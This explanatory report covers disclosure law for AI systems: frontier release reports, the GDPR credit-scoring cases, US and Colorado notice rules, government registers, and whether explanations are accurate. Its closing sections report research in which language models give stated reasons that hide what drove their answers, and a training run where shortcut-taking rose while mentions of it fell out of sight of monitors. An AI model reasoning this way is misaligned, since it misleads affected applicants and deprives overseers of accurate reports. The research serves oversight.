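OpenAI defined its "Critical" threshold before it released Astra. It announced that Astra had reached the threshold and tightened its security, but still released the model. A "Critical" rating describes what a model can do and does not by itself mean that the model is too dangerous to sell. The decision to release it depends on how much risk OpenAI thinks remains after the safeguards.

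The conditions also leave OpenAI to judge how many systems count as "many" and which ones are well protected. A stricter reading might have kept Astra at High. The Code requires at least one tier above the model's current one. If Critical is still the top of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale, the company needs a new tier for Europe.

The evidence that would best support the rating, such as a working exploit for an unfixed flaw, is also the hardest to publish because criminals could use it. California allows a developer to redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply to Astra's card if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The public can then compare OpenAI's definition with its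 conclusion, but has to take much of the evidence linking them on trust. The AI Office is entitled to the unredacted version, unless national security law requires redactions.

A release report also goes out of date quickly. On 22 September OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works all day without prompting raises different risks from a chatbot, even if the underlying model is the same. California requires a new report if the developer has substantially modified the model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The Code requires an update when a material change in how people use the model undermines the case for accepting its risks, even if the developer hasn't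 retrained it.

### Binding promises or prescribed steps

The state laws mostly make a developer's own promises legally binding. A company that violates its own framework can face a fine, and in Illinois an independent auditor will check compliance every year from 2028. The Code instead prescribes many of the steps, such as defining measurable risk tiers, including a safety margin and not proceeding if the risk is too high.

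There are good reasons for the American approach. Developers know their models best, and testing methods change faster than legislatures can amend a statute. Hacking tests written into law in 2024 would have revealed little about Astra. Publication also lets researchers, customers and competitors compare frameworks, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives them some reason to believe what they read. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency, but that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

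When promises are legally binding, companies have an incentive to make them vague. A company that has promised not to release any model that solves more than 15 of 40 hacking tasks would break the law by releasing the model that solved 17. A competitor that promised only "appropriate safeguards for concerning capabilities" could release the same model legally. New York's requirement for detail reduces this advantage, but a detailed framework can still contain a lenient threshold.

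The first company could also raise its limit from 15 to 20 before the launch. All three states allow this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the justification doesn't have to be a good one.

Developers often revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The newsletter frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement overall, particularly for its new tracked capability levels and higher security standard, but criticised it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Developers sometimes do more than the law requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, includes capability levels for harmful manipulation, which the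 state laws don't require.

The Code leaves developers less room to be vague. A signatory can't replace its risk tiers for weapons or cyberattacks with a general promise, and any new version of its framework must remain at least state of the art. It must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

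This approach also has drawbacks. Officials need the expertise to read hundreds of pages of test results, and steps that suit today's models may be wasted on later ones. The leading developers largely set the "state of the art" standard themselves. If they all adopted lenient thresholds, the AI Office would have to argue that the whole industry was wrong.

The Code seems to protect better against a careless developer, because it requires the company to measure the danger and to stop if its own criteria aren't met. The state laws make it easier for outsiders to notice when those criteria are too loose. Most of the largest developers are subject to both, so the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the EU rules since August 2026, can question a lenient threshold that appears in a Californian framework.

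## What affected people and the public must be told

A developer's technical file or release report won't help a loan applicant find out why a bank turned her down. Four other kinds of disclosure deal with her case, or with the use of such systems in general:

- notice that an organisation uses software to make or support a decision;
- reasons for the decision about her;
- access to the data behind it, and a way to correct them;
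- a public register of systems, in which journalists and researchers can find a tool that never affected them.

A law can require one of these without the others. New York City, for example, makes employers tell candidates that they use an automated hiring tool, but it doesn't entitle rejected candidates to reasons.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give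 their view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for them. To use either article, someone must identify a solely automated decision and the company that made it, which is difficult when one company calculates a score and another uses it.

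That was the problem in the *SCHUFA* case. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

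The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The CJEU (2023) held that it is. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

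Under a narrower reading, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could have replied that it made no decision and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also makes SCHUFA's scoring illegal unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception in national law, a German provision on credit scores, and had serious doubts about it because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left this question to the German court.

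The ruling applies only when the decision-maker "draws strongly" on the score. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off and another gives the same score a small weight beside income and savings, the agency has made a decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. The agency may not know how each bank uses its scores. Little in the reasoning is specific to credit, so it could plausibly cover a hiring score like Eightfold's if a European employer rejected everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

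### What an explanation must contain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed that she had very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

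Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the judgment, so CK sued again. The court appointed an expert, who said the agency had to disclose at least the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires.

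The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. A formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

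The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might write that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, though such a statement may not be true of the model. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed CK, the agency must explain how it produced the profile that led to the refusal.

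A company can't withhold an explanation merely by claiming that it contains trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Because the interests must be weighed case by case, the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

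This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, but the applicant has to rely on someone else to check the explanation. CK can verify her date of birth and address, which the general right of access covers, but she can't recalculate her score without the formula. She might want to, because what the agency first told her apparently didn't match what it told the phone company. Enforcing the right is also slow. In this dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, the CJEU's answer came more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour.

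### Decisions that a person makes with software

If a loan officer makes the decision and the credit score is one consideration among several, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

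Article 86 depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so people probably can't use it before those rules start in December 2027. It gives no right where the provider has exempted its system from the high-risk category, or where other EU law already grants the same right. People who receive a fully automated refusal therefore still have to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 also puts the duty to explain on the bank, which may have bought a model it can't explain. In *SCHUFA* the CJEU avoided this problem by holding the company that calculated the score responsible. Under the AI Act, the bank has to rely on the developer's instructions for use.

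In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the present text, a lender that could employ loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide. The change would make the contract exception easier to use, though borrowers could still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise text from the member states that appeared to drop the change.

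The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until they do, the current Article 22 applies.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

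American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can cite recent missed payments, for example, but not just a low score.

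If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the bureau's name, the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

This duty applies however automated the decision was, so nobody has to settle whether a score counts as a decision. But the reasons given can leave out how far the applicant fell short. Someone told that her debts are too high doesn't learn whether paying off $500 or $15,000 would have changed the decision. She would learn this from the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

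### Colorado's notices and explanations

Colorado's act covers jobs, housing and other consequential decisions as well as credit, starting with decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the deployer to provide:

1. A clear and conspicuous notice before it uses the software, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent link or posting close to where people apply is enough.
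2. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the software played. Adverse outcomes include refusals, and also prices or terms so much worse than other people's that they are likely to limit access.
3. On request, the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has supplied these details.
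4. On request, instructions for obtaining and correcting personal data.
5. On request, a human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The human reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also look at the available primary evidence and not default to that output. But the act doesn't expressly entitle the rejected person to those principal factors. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that its software ranked all 200 applicants and that it interviewed only the top 20, without explaining why the software ranked her 57th. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027 and could use them to ask for more detail.

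The right to correction covers facts but excludes opinions, predictions and scores. An applicant can have a missing degree added to her file, but she can't demand a change to the prediction that she would do the job badly. The deployer may withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her it has done so. Unlike a European company, it doesn't have to show the secret to a court or authority first.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the number of exemptions for industries likely to use these tools. For example, insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act also doesn't apply to health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

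The older Colorado Privacy Act also lets some people opt out of some of the profiling that companies use for important decisions. The company's privacy notice must explain the logic of the profiling and say whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act doesn't address how the two sets of rules fit together.

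### California's opt-out

California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day as Colorado's act but give people more say before the decision. Francis and Gluck explain that a business must notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and tell those who ask how it used the technology on them. The notice must say what the business will use the technology for, how it works, and what happens to people who opt out.

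The opt-out has large exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a qualified human who has the authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse opt-outs from a hiring tool that it uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most rejected applicants would therefore have to rely on the right of access, which covers the logic behind the output and how the business used it in the decision. The rules don't require a business to explain a rejection unless the applicant asks, so applicants need to know they have this right.

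California's list of covered decisions includes lending, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that banks collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Many loan applicants will have to rely on federal credit laws instead.

### One refused loan in Frankfurt and Denver

Suppose that in January 2027 a woman applies online for a loan, either €10,000 in Frankfurt or $10,000 in Denver. A credit agency gives her a score of 590, and the bank's software refuses everyone below 620. The agency's file wrongly lists a phone bill as unpaid.

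In Frankfurt she is also protected by the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, lenders must tell applicants about a refusal without delay. If a lender assessed an applicant's creditworthiness automatically, the applicant also has the right to an explanation and a human review.

| | Frankfurt | Denver |
|---|---|---|
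| Before the decision | Information that the bank decides automatically, with the logic and likely consequences | A notice or link stating that the bank uses decision software |
| With the refusal, without asking | The fact that the bank refused her automatically, and how to contest this | The main reasons or how to request them; her score and the factors that lowered it; the agency's name; the software's role |
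| If she asks | The data about her, and an explanation of how the agency and the bank used them | The software's name, version and developer; the types and sources of data; a free copy of her credit report |
| The phone bill | Correction by the agency | Correction by the agency after a dispute |
| Human review | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable |

In Denver, the bank can usually combine the federal and state disclosures in one letter if it meets both sets of requirements. The applicant learns more there without asking than she would in Frankfurt, and seeing "unpaid account" among the reasons would probably lead her to the phone bill. In Frankfurt she has to make a request, which the agency must normally answer within a month, but she could then learn that her score would have been 640 without the bill, enough to get the loan.

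If she applied for a job in Denver instead, and the employer scored her with its own software, she would lose most of this. The federal duty to give reasons covers credit, not hiring, so she would be told only the software's role, its name, and the types and sources of data it used. That is more than Eightfold or PayPal told Erin Kistler, but it wouldn't explain why she scored badly.

### What public registers contain

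Notices reach only people who deal with the organisation, and explanations reach only people it has refused. Registers are meant to show everyone else which systems exist. In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI systems in the federal government, partly to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted the answers in the fixed fields and coded the descriptions by hand to see what departments had written about data, uncertainty, training and the discretion left to staff.

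| What the register contains | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Systems | 409 |
| Federal organisations with an entry, out of more than 200 | 42 |
| Systems for use by government employees | 86.3% |
| Systems in development | 44% |
| Systems in production | 39% |
| Systems that use personal information | 21.4% |
| Systems whose entry doesn't specify this | 24.4% |

About 88 systems use personal information, and the public can't tell whether another 100 or so do. Many entries describe the data only as "internal documents" or the like. Departments wrote a lot about efficiency and technical capabilities but little about training or how staff check the output. Many entries don't mention errors or limitations.

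This hardly matters to the public for a legal search tool or a translation program, but it matters more for the border agency's Fuzzy Search, which ranks and flags travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data. The entry contains almost nothing on how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether a match leads to a second look or to an automatic search.

Some systems may be missing. The researchers found no entry named Chinook, a publicly criticized tool that Canada's immigration department uses to process visitor visas and study and work permits. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news still won't find it under that name. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 303 automated government tools in Canada, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment.

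The study examines what departments wrote, so it can't show how carefully officers use these systems. It also treats gaps in the descriptions as evidence of how the government thinks about AI, though some may exist only because someone filled in a short form in a hurry. Either way, the register is more useful to a researcher who wants a list of systems to investigate than to someone who wants to challenge a decision.

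Records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard supply more of the missing context. Each record includes a short summary for the public and explains who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, how staff oversee it, and what risks the organisation has identified. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so it leaves out much of the office software that fills the Canadian register. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than statute. Departments were slow to comply, and public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025.

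Providers of high-risk AI systems, including private companies, will have to register them in an EU database. Public authorities will also have to register their use of these systems, but private deployers won't. A borrower could therefore look up a credit-scoring model without finding out which banks use it. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the authorities can see, so the public could look up a city council's hiring tool but not a border agency's system for flagging travellers.

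## How explanations are produced and whether they are accurate

An explanation can help a refused applicant only if it is accurate, and that depends on how the company produced it. Some models are simple enough for a person to read, so the reasons follow from the formula, and anyone who has the formula can check them by arithmetic. For more complicated models, companies run a separate calculation after the decision to work out which facts mattered, and the result depends on choices the company makes in setting up that calculation. A language model can also write its own account of its reasoning, but this account is generated text and may not match how the model reached the answer.

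### One refusal with several true explanations

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments

and approves everyone who scores at least 5. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. This model is readable, since each €10,000 of income adds two points and each missed payment costs three. But the formula alone doesn't settle whether she should blame her income or her payment record.

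Feature attribution answers this by dividing the gap between her score and a reference score among the facts about her. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the score. The order of the swaps can matter, so the method averages over all possible orders. The contribution of fact i is

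φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of facts and the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score of someone who has the real applicant's values for the facts in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

The reference is an average applicant with an income of €45,000, 0.5 missed payments and a score of 7.5. Replacing the average income with the real applicant's lowers the score to 6.5, and then replacing the missed payments as well lowers it to 2. Income therefore contributes −1 and missed payments −4.5. The order doesn't affect these contributions because the two facts don't interact in this formula. The lender can truthfully write that missed payments were the main reason.

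A different reference can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the applicants who barely pass earn €49,000 on average and have missed an average of 1.6 payments, which gives a score of exactly 5. Compared with them, the applicant loses 1.8 points through her income and 1.2 through missed payments, so income becomes the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B allows US lenders to compare a refused applicant either with all applicants or with those who just passed. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore truthfully give the same person different principal reasons.

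A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If x is the real applicant, f the score and d a measure of the distance between two applicants, it is the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 5.

One fewer missed payment would bring the applicant's score to 8 − 3 = 5, and €15,000 more income would bring it to 11 − 6 = 5. Which change is smaller depends on how d weighs missed payments against income. One solution is to divide each change by the amount that missed payments or income typically vary among applicants. If incomes typically vary by €20,000 and missed payments by one, the income change is smaller (0.75 against 1). If incomes vary by €10,000 instead, the payment change is smaller (1 against 1.5).

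The counterfactual that is closest by either distance may not be the one the applicant prefers. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 paid online participants chose the counterfactuals they preferred. Their choice matched the mathematically closest one in only 63.81% of cases. A counterfactual may also require a change that the applicant can't make. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes facts that an applicant can influence, such as income, from those she can't, such as age. A missed payment falls between the two, because she can't undo it but may be able to wait until the lender stops counting it.

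All of these explanations are true, but they would lead her to do different things. If she hears about the missed payments, she may pay her bills on time for a year and reapply. If she hears only about the €15,000, she may look for a better-paid job or give up. The lender chooses which explanation she hears, and it can mention only income if it would rather not discuss how harshly it treats missed payments.

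### Why methods disagree

With two facts and a simple formula, the differences come from the choice of comparison. In real models, explanations can also disagree because facts interact. Suppose the applicant's short time at her address lowers her score by 1.8 points compared with the average, and the lender takes off another point if someone earns less than €45,000 and has missed more than one payment. Shapley values split that extra point equally between income and missed payments. A simpler method resets one fact at a time to its average and measures how far the score rises, which attributes the whole extra point to each of the two facts.

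| Method | Missed payments | Income | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −5.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Resetting one fact at a time | −5.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

If the lender gives her the top two reasons, they will include her address under the first method and her income under the second.

*GRANITE* (2026) identifies this treatment of interactions as one of two main causes of disagreement between attribution methods. The other is correlation. If people in some postcodes earn less, certain versions of the Shapley calculation attribute part of the decision to postcode even if the model never uses it, while others attribute none. This matters for discrimination claims because one lender's letter could cite a postcode that the model never used, and another's could omit that the lender's income rule mostly affects people in a few districts.

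Explanation methods can disagree substantially. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, describes an older comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the facts in the same order and 0 that their orders are unrelated. The review also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of properties that most people would want, so better software won't remove the problem.

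The same review reasonably argues that many of the methods measure different things, so they would be expected to differ. Disagreement shows that a method is unreliable only if it gives different orders with the same reference, settings and model. This defence doesn't help the applicant much, because the lender won't normally state in her letter which quantity it measured.

Changing the model can change the reasons too, even if the decisions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree on their predictions can still differ in their attributions, depending on the type of model. It also cites work from 2022 in which Shapley-based attributions shifted when researchers retrained the same kind of model from a different random starting point. A lender that updates its model could refuse the same applicants as before but give some of them different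 reasons.

### How people read explanations

Even a correct explanation can leave the reader with a false belief. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an imaginary applicant for a higher credit card limit. The model that scored the applicant was a small neural network with six inputs. Participants answered questions about a chart of Shapley values, a counterfactual, and curves that plotted the score against one input at a time.

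The nine participants mostly read the displayed information correctly but drew conclusions that it couldn't support. Seven assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones in the original decision. The applicant with two missed payments would make the same mistake if she learned that €15,000 more in income would have been enough and concluded that income was her main problem. Four participants assumed that the Shapley chart showed what would happen if a fact changed. One of them reasoned that because three facts had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and should go up, but more missed payments would hurt an application.

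The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each saw either a Shapley chart or the curves, with a short note on what it showed, and answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Without further help, people recognised only 28.7% of these questions with the Shapley chart and 16.4% with the curves. Other participants first practised with a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation couldn't show and offered a more suitable one. They recognised 65.7% and 60.6% respectively, without the chatbot during the test.

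A real applicant has more at stake than a paid participant and may read more carefully, but is unlikely to get a practice session. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires of explanations, also described a Shapley plot as confusing, and two thought it could mislead. Still, one expert said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because the plot shows them where to ask further questions.

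Counterfactuals haven't done especially well in tests, although they look easier and the CJEU suggested they could be enough under the GDPR. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations that listed the important facts. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares a counterfactual that names a single value, such as an income of €55,000, with one that gives a range. Only the range significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation.

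A reader given a single value may also assume that anything beyond it works too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who is told to raise her account balance to $14,000. She would naturally suppose that $15,000 is at least as good, and that the lender would give similar people similar advice. Both assumptions hold for the formula above, where more income always helps, but either can fail for a complicated model, which may approve her at $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000.

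### When a language model explains another system's decision

Many decisions follow written rules, and organisations increasingly use language models to write the letters explaining them. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested whether such letters help people who act on them. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals under seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of the US rules for food aid, student aid and public housing. Because the rules were exact, a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation would reverse the decision.

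In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies them. Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over $100,000 but did not mention the home. If the family spends the excess and reapplies, the agency will refuse them again because of the home. Either of two changes was enough in the loan formula, but under rules like these the family needs both. An explanation that mentions only one is true but doesn't tell them how to qualify.

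When a refusal had several reasons, the strongest commercial models included enough information for a successful change in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. Both groups did worse as the number of independent reasons rose. An explanation can also include the right facts without giving good advice. When Arunkumar V told three small models to state exactly what the person should change and then made those changes, the request met the rules in only 17% to 21% of cases.

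The usual quality check is to ask other language models whether the reasons in an explanation are correct. These judges gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their marks barely distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. The best of them did well when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the model writing the explanation to name every rule behind the refusal also helped all the weaker models.

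The cases were artificial, so these percentages don't show how often real agencies send bad letters. But an agency that has the rules in software can easily remedy the problem by calculating the full list of reasons and having the language model put them into plain words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for credit, where language models were better suited to describing an auditable ranking of facts than to producing the ranking themselves.

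### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

The problem is harder when the language model makes the decision itself, for example by reading résumés and recommending whom to interview. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer could easily copy that text into a rejection letter. Experiments are needed to determine whether the text reflects what drove the answer.

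Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether reasoning models acknowledge what influences their answers, using a test that Anthropic researchers had used in 2025. Twelve models whose weights anyone can download each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help and again with each of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion about the right answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and averaged 53.9% for hints that gave a user's opinion.

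A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An applicant would normally see only the final answer. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models were also answering exam questions, not making hiring decisions. Still, a recruiter's note such as "I don't think she's a good fit" is quite similar to a user's opinion about the right answer, and a model could follow the note but give the candidate's experience as the reason.

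A model's stated reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when the prompt contains no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that some models gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering did this less often, but still did it sometimes.

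Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who might resign, and asked 18 models to decide the first case and explain the decision. Five other models then predicted the decision in the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

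gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about how they decide.

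But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Discrimination lawyers worry about this pattern, in which a neutral reason is given for a choice that depended on sex. It wasn't typical, though. On the income questions, misleading explanations became more common with changes in education, but not with changes in sex, race or age.

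Young's results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues because they measured different things. Explanations can be informative on average even if some leave out the factor that decided a particular case. A legal duty to give reasons applies to each decision, so even a 5% rate of badly misleading explanations is a serious problem. At that rate, an employer that rejects 20,000 people a year would mislead 1,000 of them.

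Asking the model for a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed its decision, doesn't solve the problem either. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), leading models nearly always proposed a change that reversed their decision, but it was usually much larger than necessary. For example, a borrower who needed €15,000 more to qualify for a loan might be told she needed €60,000 more.

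Training can also make written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning credit without doing the task properly, for instance with code that passes the tests but doesn't work. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

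In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, an employer or lender that trains its model never to mention postcodes in its reasons may end up with a model that still uses postcodes without mentioning them.

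### Reasons that someone can check

The GDPR requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A language model's account of its own reasoning doesn't establish what those were, so an employer that copies it into a letter is giving a reason it hasn't verified. Attributions and counterfactuals are a better basis because they come from the model's measured behaviour. But a company could still pick whichever true explanation is most convenient in each case, so it should choose the method, the reference applicant and the distance measure before it sees individual cases, and record those choices.

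Any check starts with the logs, because an investigator can use them to rerun the decision. But logs don't record why the system made that decision. Even if they include a language model's written reasoning, that doesn't prove the model made the decision for those reasons.

Rerunning the model with changed inputs comes closer to showing what affected its decision. Before the lender tells an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, it can make that change to the application and see whether the model approves it. This takes seconds and would have caught most of the useless advice in Arunkumar V's test. The same technique can uncover unstated reasons. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models by giving them identical résumés under different names and asking how qualified each candidate is. Economists first used this method on human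 employers.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of runs isn't enough. If a model recommends a candidate in 62 of 100 runs as Daniel and 48 of 100 as Danielle, the gap is about twice its standard error, and a careful tester would want several hundred more runs. The test also covers only the facts the tester thinks to change. Removing the effect of the name doesn't help if the model infers sex from a women's football club further down the page.

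Readable models are the easiest to check, because the formula used to make the decision also explains it. A more complicated model may predict better, however. A lender can measure the difference by fitting both kinds to the same past loans and comparing their errors on loans not used in the fitting. If the complicated model would avoid only a few more defaults, that seems a weak reason to give applicants explanations that nobody can verify by hand.

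Even with a readable model, the lender can still choose which true explanation to put in its letter to the applicant. But if the applicant also has the formula, she can work out the other explanations herself, including a single missed payment that the lender didn't mention.

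## What New York City's hiring audits showed

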